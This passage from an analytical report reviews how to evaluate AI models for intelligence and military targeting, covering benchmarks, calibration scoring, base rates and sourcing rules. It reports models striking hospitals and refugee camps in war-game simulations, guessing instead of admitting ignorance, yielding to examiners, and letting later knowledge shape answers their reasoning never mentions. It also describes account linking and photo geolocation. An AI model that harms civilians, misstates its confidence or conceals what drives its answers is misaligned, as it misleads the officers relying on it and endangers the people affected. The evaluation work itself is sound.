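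Even a faint memory of the outcome can noticeably lower a model's measured error. Zhang and Stadie show that if leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome, the squared error falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give 40% to an event that did happen. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If a half-remembered news story raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to the true outcome, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

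Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 200 forecasting questions that had resolved before all of the models' training cutoffs and about 275 that had resolved afterwards. Without further instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 left 52% of that gap. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to intelligence work, where it closed only a third of the gap. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so an evaluator who read only that reasoning would have missed that knowledge of those events was affecting the answers.

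The choice of questions can give answers away too. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 asks whether a ceasefire will collapse before 2030 and says that the answer is already known. The answer must be yes, because nobody could yet know that the ceasefire had lasted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions that the evaluator could have resolved whichever way events had gone. It also warns that search results can reflect later events even when the search is limited to earlier dates. In one example, a search returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

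### What the existing tests measure

Public tests cover parts of the work. In Anthropic's account-linking test, models read simulated posts from four platforms and had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did about as well on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on a typical sample that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic doesn't report how accurately analysts link the same accounts, so the comparison covers only speed.

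On social media photographs, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture was taken, have a median error of 151 km, though on different images. An estimate that is off by 37 km can be good enough to identify a city but not a building, and the model placed only 24% of the photographs within 1 km. In the Twitter test, at least one of six models placed 8% of users within 1 km of home, and Anthropic attributes about a sixth of those successes mostly to luck. These results suggest that the models can narrow a search, but they don't support using a model's estimate as a target's position.

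*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests planning. Its benchmark gives a model the orders, maps and spreadsheets from a training scenario, along with questions written by military experts. Some questions describe missions that cannot succeed, to see whether the model notices. GPT-4o got 58% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 52%, Claude Haiku 4.5 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 22%. These are old models, and the ranking is also doubtful because each had only ten steps to open files and answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 20 hardest questions right, and Palnitkar and colleagues attribute many failures to models describing their plans at length until they ran out of steps. A more useful finding is that models often tried to answer the easiest questions from general knowledge without opening the files.

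*BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can match a series of numbers to a description such as "rises, then levels off". Models did better when they saw the numbers as a chart. When they had to say whether a description fitted, a task where guessing would get 50% right, the best model got 97% on one set of artificial series but only 79% on stock prices and 69% on newborns' heart rates. *Testing Time* (2025), from NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, recommends the benchmark to intelligence agencies as a measure of reasoning about time, including sequences of events and their causes. This recommendation goes too far, because the test strips out all the dates and has no questions about causes. The benchmark is better suited to checking whether a model can read a chart of, say, daily truck traffic.

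In the most lifelike test, the US Army War College gave four models the oral examination that its senior officers take. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.33, while ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. The follow-up questions revealed weaknesses that a written test could have missed. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current, and all four models tended to give way when an examiner disagreed. However, the examiners knew that they were grading machines. One gave grades that averaged in the A range but later, in a survey, described the performance as below average to failing. The college calls the test MilBench, but Army Futures Command uses the same name for an unrelated test of Army knowledge.

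*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules of war. Language models turned passages from US legal and ethics documents into multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with 95.4% right, and the weakest model got 81.1%. Models this old score so highly that the test can hardly distinguish between current ones. The source documents are also public, so models may have memorised them. Some questions have nothing to do with force, such as a published example about how an ethics official should handle a query about a senior officer's financial disclosure.

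GPT-4o looked less reliable when it had to choose targets itself. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran simulated air conflicts in which six copies of one model played rival states for 14 turns. On each turn, a state could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, including strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and three other civilian targets. GPT-4o struck at least one civilian target in about a third of its simulations, Gemini 2.5 in a sixth and Llama 3.1 in two thirds. Such strikes were a small share of all choices, with Llama averaging 3.47 per simulation out of a possible 252 actions.

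Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The test can show whether a model would choose to hit a hospital, but because every target was labeled correctly, it can't show whether the model would notice that a database mislabels a school as part of a military compound.

The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark measures models' preferences. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what states should do in a crisis and stated that the questions have no correct answers. CSIS's guide to the results, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, reports that on one set of questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. An evaluator can use such a test to find out whether a new model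 recommends force more often than the old one, but not whether its judgements are accurate.

| Test | Size | Source of the right answers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account linking | 200 tasks in two invented settings | Built into the simulated posts | Natural writing; accuracy of human analysts |
| Locating photos and users | 6,000 photos; 1,697 users | Location tags hidden from the model | Tracking in near real time; sparsely populated areas |
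| MilSCORE | Over 100 questions, 60 of them scored | Military experts | Any second scenario |
| BEDTime | 46,843 series | Existing descriptions | Dates, causes and intelligence data |
| MilBench | 4 models, 3 panels, 8 examiners | Examiners' grades | Blind grading |
| ARMOR 2025 | 519 questions | US legal and ethics documents | Deception and unreliable sensors |
| Red Lines and Grey Zones | 90 simulations | Labels on the target menu | Human players; wrongly labelled targets |
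| Critical Foreign Policy Decisions | 400 scenarios, 66,473 questions | None | Accuracy |

### The case against general benchmarks

In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* (CSIS, December 2025), Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that general benchmarks don't fit defence work because they use clean data and clear tasks, whereas military staffs work with missing information and an enemy trying to deceive them. Success is also harder to define. A coding benchmark can put a price on each problem a model solves, but a military plan has to balance the mission, the risk to the force and the law. Jensen and Atalan would judge a model as they would a junior staff officer, by how well it interprets the commander's intent and copes with ambiguity. They also call for uplift studies, which compare people doing the same task with and without AI.

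Two researchers who searched a public archive found that only about 2% of AI benchmark studies concern defence, and that most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. Because the archive is public, their count leaves out classified tests. They also have a stake in this finding, since they are proposing a new set of defence benchmarks and cite their own foreign policy benchmark as a promising example.

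Their main point is still sound, but a military theme doesn't make a test realistic. MilBench and ARMOR 2025 mostly test what a model knows about strategy and law, which general benchmarks already do for other subjects. Defence tests mainly lack messy source material with a known answer. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing this, with 5,525 questions about 415 published reports on conflicts, sanctions and similar topics. Search software nearly always located the right report, but models struggled to answer even when given the right passages, especially when a question required inference or risk assessment.

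### Spreading cases over conditions

A model's average score can hide a high error rate under a particular condition. Suppose a model gets six of 300 cases wrong, an error rate of 2%. If all six errors are among the 30 cases that use a particular Arabic dialect, the error rate for those cases is 20%. The 2% figure would badly mislead a commander in a region where people speak that dialect.

Older press accounts reported that Maven's image recognition did much worse in snow than in clear conditions. An evaluator who had tested it only on pictures of deserts would have missed the problem. These accounts describe earlier computer-vision models, so they don't show how Maven performs today.

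For a language model, the conditions that matter include:

- terrain, because a description such as "the building by the river" may fit one place in a desert and fifty in a delta
- language, including dialect, slang and machine translation
- the amount of reporting, because with a single report there is nothing to check it against
- the age of the data, with some old entries that are still right and some that a newer source contradicts

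Existing tests cover these conditions poorly. GeopoliticalQA uses only English reports, and 94% of them date from 2022 or later. MilSCORE takes all its questions from one scenario.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Three terrains, three languages, two amounts of reporting and two ages of data make 36 combinations, so 300 cases would give only about eight per combination. Evaluators can instead add cases where they expect more errors, then weight the results to match real use. If dialect reports make up 30% of the test but 5% of the work, their error rate should have a 5% weight in the overall rate. Evaluators should still report the dialect result separately.

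### How many cases are enough

A perfect test score doesn't show that a model makes no errors. If a model errs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that errs 1% of the time therefore has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting 300 cases right, and a worse model has a smaller chance. After 300 correct answers, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence.

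When a test produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest error rate consistent with the result. To show that errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error. The same rule produced the 61,000 flights in the Patriot example. A single error raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 300 cases to about 475. If developers fix that error and rerun the same 300 cases, a perfect score isn't new evidence, because they now know what is in the test.

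The reference answers also have to be accurate enough. In GeopoliticalQA, a language model wrote them, and a second model judged that 8% seriously misrepresented their sources. Solopova and colleagues removed the items that the second model rated poor, but three human experts who checked a sample agreed only modestly about quality. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a test can't show that a model's error rate is below 1%, because a perfect model would be marked wrong on 2% of the questions.

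The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose an evaluator writes ten questions about each of 30 reports. If the model misreads a report, it may get several of the ten wrong together, so the 300 questions provide less information than 300 questions about separate reports. By a standard formula, *n* questions are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of questions per report and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5 (an invented value), the 300 questions are equivalent to about 55, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is probably below about 5%. If the model always gets all ten questions about a report right or all ten wrong, the 300 are equivalent to 30, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

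Several of the public tests have this problem. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark gets its 66,473 questions by swapping country names in 400 scenarios. This is a good way to test whether a model treats countries differently, but it adds little information about how the model would respond to a new scenario. The War College calculated that Claude's lead was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it treated 57 category grades as independent even though the same panels awarded them, three categories at a time. Claude led in all three panels, so it may well be the best of the four models, but the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

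Running the same case many times has the same limitation. Ten runs show how consistent a model is on that case, but they count as one case. An evaluator with a tight budget learns more from a new scenario than from ten more questions about an old one. Evaluators should report the number of separate scenarios alongside the number of questions.

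## Measuring whether stated probabilities are right

An evaluator who has enough cases with reliable answers can compare a model's stated probabilities with those answers. A model can get most cases right and still give useless probabilities. If it calls everything "very likely", for example, an officer with time to recheck only ten buildings can't tell which ten to choose.

### Seven bands for likelihood

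Vague words for probability can badly mislead readers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of working, but wrote to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this as encouragement. ICD 203 reduces the risk by tying each permitted term to a range of probabilities.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
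|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of terms, and analysts who mix the two must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring bands share a boundary, so a judgement at exactly 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". An evaluator should decide how to treat such cases before scoring.

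The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, and the two can differ widely. If months of camera footage show trucks at the warehouse on half the days, an analyst can say with high confidence that there is a roughly even chance of trucks tomorrow. Another analyst with one second-hand report might think it likely that the warehouse holds rockets, but with low confidence.

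An evaluator can score likelihood against outcomes, but has to test confidence another way, such as by adding a relevant new report and measuring how far the probability moves. It should generally move more when confidence is low. Researchers who study language models usually use "confidence" to mean the probability that a model's answer is correct, which is likelihood in ICD 203's terms. The rest of this section follows their usage.

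### What models mean by "likely"

A model can use ICD 203's probability words to mean different probabilities from those the directive assigns. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5, to assign probabilities to eleven expressions, and compared the answers with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher probabilities for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", a word not on ICD 203's scale, which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

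In a second test, they gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. Leading models gave numbers close to the original, while a few models did no better than chance. An evaluator can easily repeat this test with the directive's own terms.

Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work on how models interpret other people's probability words. A model read the same word as a higher probability when it described a statement the model already rated as true, and the effect was much larger than in people. A model summarizing a source could therefore change "likely" to "very likely" because it already rated the claim as true.

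Even a model that matches everyday usage perfectly would sometimes break ICD 203. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median readings from a survey of people, including 20% for "unlikely" and 10% for "improbable". ICD 203 uses both words for 20–45%. The model might therefore call a 10% chance "improbable", and an officer who knows the directive would read that as at least 20%. The simplest remedy is to put the directive's scale in the prompt, ask for both a word and a number, and have software check that they match.

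### Scoring 200 judgements

Suppose a model makes 200 judgements about whether buildings still serve the purpose recorded in a database, and the evaluator later learns the truth about each. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Stated probability | Judgements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | None |

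In the directive's terms, the judgements that the model called "very likely" came true only as often as "likely" ones should.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of judgements in each group. Here it is (100 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0) / 200 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each judgement's stated probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the judgement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A judgement at 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so the first group, with 75 true judgements and 25 false ones, adds 75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81, or 21.0. The other groups add 13.8 and 8.4. Dividing the total of 43.2 by the 200 judgements gives a Brier score of 0.216.

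Because the score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25.

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. In the formulas, *N* is the number of judgements, *n* is the number in a group, *f* is the probability stated for that group, *o* is the share of the group that was true, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all judgements that were true. Here *b* is 126/200, or 0.63.

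- Reliability is the sum of *n*(*f* − *o*)² over the groups, divided by *N*. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Here it is 0.012.
- Resolution is the sum of *n*(*o* − *b*)² over the groups, divided by *N*. It measures how well the forecaster separates cases that are true from cases that are not. Here it is 0.029.
- Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). It depends only on the cases, and here it is 0.233.

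Three quarters of the resolution comes from the 40 judgements that the model put at 30%. The model is fairly good at picking out doubtful entries but poor at separating strong entries from middling ones. Entries it put at 90% were true 75% of the time, and entries it put at 70% were true 65% of the time, so an officer would be wrong to assume that the first group was much safer.

A forecaster who says 63% about every building has a calibration error and a reliability term of zero, because exactly 63% of the judgements are true. But the resolution is also zero, because every building gets the same number, which doesn't help an officer choose which ones to recheck. The Brier score includes resolution, so the imperfectly calibrated model scores better than this base-rate forecaster, with 0.216 against 0.233, though the improvement is only 7%.

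Calibration error should therefore never be the only score in a test report. The error also depends on how the software groups the judgements. If one group runs from 90% to 100%, overconfidence at 99% can cancel out underconfidence at 91%. The three-part split is exact only when every judgement in a group has the same stated probability. Small groups also make the result depend more on chance. With only 40 judgements at 30%, the perfect match in the example could easily be a coincidence.

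### When real targets are rare

Real targets are often rare among the candidates, as missiles were in the Patriot example. In another invented example, 2% of the 10,000 buildings in an area are weapons stores. A model flags 95% of the stores (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the other buildings (its specificity). It flags 190 of the 200 stores, but also 490 of the 9,800 other buildings. Only 190 of the 680 flagged buildings, about 28%, are weapons stores.

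A test can easily hide this. Evaluators often make half their cases real targets, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to include enough real targets. In such a test, 95% of the flagged buildings would be stores, which is odds of 19 to 1. The odds before any flag were even, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. In the field, the odds before any flag are 2 to 98, so a flag raises them to 19 × 2/98, or about 0.39 to 1, which is a 28% probability that the building is a store.

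A Brier score means little until the evaluator compares it with the score for always stating the base rate on the same cases, especially when targets are rare. If the model states 95% for each flagged building and 5% for the rest, it scores about 0.047. That is much better than the 0.216 in the earlier example, but worse than the 0.020 a forecaster would get by stating the base rate of 2% for every building. If the model instead stated the correct 28% for flagged buildings and 0.1% for the rest, it would score 0.015.

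For 90% of the flagged buildings to be real stores, the model would have to clear 99.8% of the buildings that are not stores, instead of 95%. Adding a second check is often more practical. If the second check has the same error rates as the model and makes its mistakes independently, about 88% of the buildings flagged by both are real stores. If it relies on the same outdated records, the figure can stay near 28%.

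All of this requires a base rate, which often nobody has measured. An evaluator can estimate it by having experts investigate a random sample of buildings, including ones the model didn't flag.

### Getting a probability out of a model

The scores also depend on how the evaluator obtains the probability. The table shows four methods applied to one question, whether the group still keeps rockets in the warehouse. The answers are invented.

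| Method | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 80% | The number is generated text and may follow habits of phrasing |
| Ask for a word | "Likely" | The model may not use the directive's ranges |
| Ask the same question repeatedly | "Yes" in 19 of 20 runs, or 95% | It measures consistency, and a model can make the same mistake every time |
| Read the token probabilities | 99% on "Yes" | Some suppliers don't reveal them, and earlier reasoning in the answer may already have settled the final word |

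A model's measured calibration error can depend heavily on how its probabilities are obtained. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions, asking about each option in turn, including the wrong ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error was 0.11 for token probabilities, 0.41 for stated percentages and 0.45 for confidence stated in words. With Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.32, 0.68 and 0.46, so words gave a lower error than percentages for Gemma but not for Llama. Current leading models are much more capable than these, but an evaluator who compares two of them should still use the same method for both.

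The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed them identical answers, either as their own or as a user's. Confidence in the answers presented as the model's own was higher on average by 16 points when measured by token probability, 18 points when stated as a percentage and 27 points when stated in words. This is a concern for any agency that plans, as the CIA does, to have AI both draft judgements and check drafts. An evaluator can submit each draft twice, once as the model's own work and once as a colleague's, and compare the probabilities.

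Across the same six models, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, together with the chat format, raised average accuracy from 68% to 73% but also raised the calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.22. A new version of a model can therefore be more accurate but worse calibrated than the old one.

The effect varies with the kind of training and with when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one small model on the same mathematics problems and measured each copy's confidence from its token probabilities. One copy was trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, another was rewarded for each correct final answer, and a third was trained on its own attempts with token-by-token guidance from a stronger model.

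Before any written reasoning, the rewarded copy's confidence was a worse predictor than a coin toss of which problems it would solve. After the reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the three copies'. Taking a majority vote among only its most confident tenth of attempts, instead of all of them, raised its accuracy from 57% to 63%. The same filter lowered the other two copies' accuracy by about five points each. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a way of measuring confidence that works for one model will work for its replacement.

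Developers can also train for calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) rewards a model for accurate confidence both before and after its reasoning. When the training signal was too weak, the estimates made before reasoning collapsed to a few values. An evaluator can detect this by counting how many different probabilities a model states.

### The record of human analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later judged whether the predicted events had happened. A typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability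 above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not.

Their results are worth comparing with those of the invented model.

| | Invented model | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.216 | 0.074 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.029 | 0.182 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.240 |

The analysts were slightly worse calibrated than the model, as measured by the reliability term. Their Brier score was still far better because they were much better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The reliability term doesn't show the direction of the error. The model was overconfident, while the analysts were underconfident, so events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less serious because underconfident forecasts are right more often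 than their stated probabilities suggest.

Accuracy looked slightly better because some forecasts were not scored. About 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague to judge, and about 16% of all forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes added the vague forecasts with partial scores, the Brier score rose to 0.090. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised it to 0.097. Managers, and often colleagues, had reviewed the forecasts, so the results describe an organisation's output more than the skill of individuals.

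Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found very good calibration and the same underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words instead of numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is better calibrated than the analysts it assists will therefore usually have to measure the analysts too.

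### How models compare with the best forecasters

AI systems have recently matched, or nearly matched, expert human forecasters on public questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

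*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished in the top two places in September.

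ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

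These results come from elaborate systems, and a model in a chat window may do much worse. The winner of the spring Metaculus tournament ran several news searches in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus also entered 65 simpler bots that gave various models the same plain prompt, and only one finished in the top 20. Combining more systems doesn't always help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best.

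### From public questions to target identity

Mandel and Barnes left out a quarter of the judgements in the Canadian reports because those judgements explained past or current events instead of predicting future ones. When an officer choosing targets decides what a building is used for now, the decision is more like those judgements than like a forecast, so even the best evidence about human analysts doesn't cover it.

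Good calibration in forecasting is some reason to expect good calibration in target identification, because both require weighing conflicting reports and starting from a base rate. The Metaculus questions also covered subjects from elections to space, so the AI systems' success on them does not come from one speciality.

But forecasters also have a lot of help with public questions. Many concern events that journalists follow closely, and some ForecastBench questions come with a market price that reflects other people's judgement. Others are based on long data series, so a model can work out how often something usually happens. For the warehouse, there is one second-hand report, no market price and no count of how often old "weapons storage" entries are still right, and somebody may be trying to hide the answer.

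Good overall calibration can also conceal two errors that cancel out. Suppose a model identifies 200 buildings and gives each identification an 80% probability of being correct. It is right about 95 of the 100 buildings with plenty of reporting, but only 65 of the 100 with a single source. Overall, it is right about 160 of 200, or 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But a user who works mainly with single-source reports would get a wrong answer about a third of the time from judgements marked 80%.

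Neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench tests target identification. An evaluator could run the same model and prompt on several hundred public questions and several hundred simulated target files, then compare the gaps between stated probabilities and actual outcomes in the two sets. If the results on public questions predicted where the model would be overconfident on the target files, later versions might need fewer of the expensive simulated cases. Until someone shows this, a good public score is a reason to test a model further, and evaluators should check the probabilities that officers see using cases like the ones those officers handle.

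### Correcting the probabilities

If a model is wrong in a consistent way, software can adjust its probabilities before anyone sees them. Mandel and Barnes did this for the Canadian forecasts with the formula *t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), where *f* is the original probability, *t* the corrected one and *a* a number that the evaluator chooses. The formula moves probabilities away from 50% when *a* is above 1 and towards 50% when it is below 1. They found that an *a* of 2.2 worked best, reducing the typical gap between stated probability and outcome from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 and measured the improvement using the same forecasts, so the formula would probably improve new forecasts less.

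The invented model needs the opposite correction. Setting *a* to 0.5 turns its 90% into 75%, the share that was true, and cuts the reliability term from 0.012 to about 0.0025. But it also turns 70% into 60%, when the true share was 65%, and 30% into 40%, although the 30% group was the only one that was already right. A separate correction for each group would fit these 200 cases perfectly, but it would also fit their chance variation. The evaluator should therefore fit any correction on one set of cases and check it on another.

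Temperature scaling is a common correction method for language models, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective than techniques applied during training. A model calculates its token probabilities from a set of scores, and temperature scaling first divides those scores by a constant called the temperature. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 has the same effect as setting *a* to 0.5. Later training can substantially change a model's probabilities, so each new version needs a new correction.

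Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. In the hypothetical model's case, the correction would raise 90% to 99% for judgements that are true only 75% of the time.

Recalibration also can't add information that the model lacks. The formula leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so the resolution stays at 0.029 and the best possible Brier score is 0.204. The corrected probabilities would more accurately reflect how little the model can distinguish between cases. Finding out whether officers then act differently on a 75% than on a 90% requires tests with users.

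### When the model should decline to answer

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions on many subjects to measure how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know the answer. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

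In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on these rates. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right. It guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all the questions, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model with the same knowledge but GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would get about 25% of all the questions wrong, and about 30% of its answers would be wrong.

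Both models could have the same accuracy score, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference. The firm's overall ranking only partly reflects it. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the ranking and avoiding guesses makes up 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall despite its high guessing rate. The firm changed the questions in October, so older rates aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

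The test measures what a model remembers, but analysts usually give the model documents to work from. A model that guesses freely about general knowledge might still decline to answer when the reports lack the needed information, or the reverse. An evaluator can check this by removing the report that contains the answer from some of the test cases and calculating the same rate.

A system can also decline automatically whenever the stated probability falls below a threshold, and send the case to an analyst. The right threshold depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to check a database entry, while finding and repairing a wrong entry later takes five hours. Accepting an entry unchecked saves time only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.25/5, or 5%, so the threshold should be 95%. This calculation doesn't work for a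 target nomination, where a mistake may kill civilians, and even a very high probability can't replace validation.

A threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to. With a threshold of 85%, the invented model would give the user the 100 judgements it marked 90%, and the user would expect about ten mistakes but get 25. If the model answered everything, treating its 30% judgements as "no", it would be wrong 29% of the time, and declining half the cases would lower that only to 25%. For each threshold, an evaluator should report the share of cases the system answers and its error rate on those cases.

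A single score can also cover every threshold. Artificial Analysis uses one for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Each answer scores 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²), where *p* is the probability the model gave its chosen answer and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 90% gets 99.5 points, a wrong answer at 50% gets 37.5 and a wrong answer at 90% gets 9.5. This score suits a first comparison of models, but it gives equal weight to all thresholds, and a targeting staff would never use most of them.

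A model can also decline to answer too often. One that never answers has a guessing rate of zero but is useless. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the same standard should apply to a model. Evaluators should include hard cases in which the reports do support an answer, and count each refusal to answer them as an error.

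## Checking each claim back to its source

Even if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, about one in five of its 80% judgements will be wrong, and an analyst can't tell which from the probability alone. To check a particular judgement, the analyst has to trace it back to its source reports. US intelligence agencies already have rules on citing sources, and an evaluator can use them to measure how traceable a model's output is.

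### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, dates from 2015 and sets out three main ways to describe sources.

Analysts must add a source reference citation, which is a numbered endnote, whenever the text names a source or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the document's originator, date and a unique identifier. It should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. A language model can easily break this rule, because its search program may find a summary or database entry before the report it is based on.

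A source descriptor is a short note on what makes a source more or less credible, such as its access, its motives or the age of its information. The descriptor for the warehouse report would note that the claim is second-hand and that, although the report is dated March, the rockets were there until last autumn. Analysts must take an intelligence report's descriptor from the report itself, and flag and explain any substantial change. An evaluator can therefore compare the descriptors in a model's draft with the originals and count the unexplained changes.

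A source summary statement assesses the sources together, including which matter most and which corroborate one another. The directive strongly encourages these statements but doesn't require them, even though they are the natural place to disclose that several citations have the same origin.

The directive covers only the types of product that agencies designate. In urgent cases, including time-sensitive military operations, an agency can issue a product without full sourcing if it adds the sourcing and reissues the product within 30 days. A strike could easily happen before then, so an evaluator should test the sourcing that an officer would have when making the decision.

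### What ICS 206-01 adds on AI

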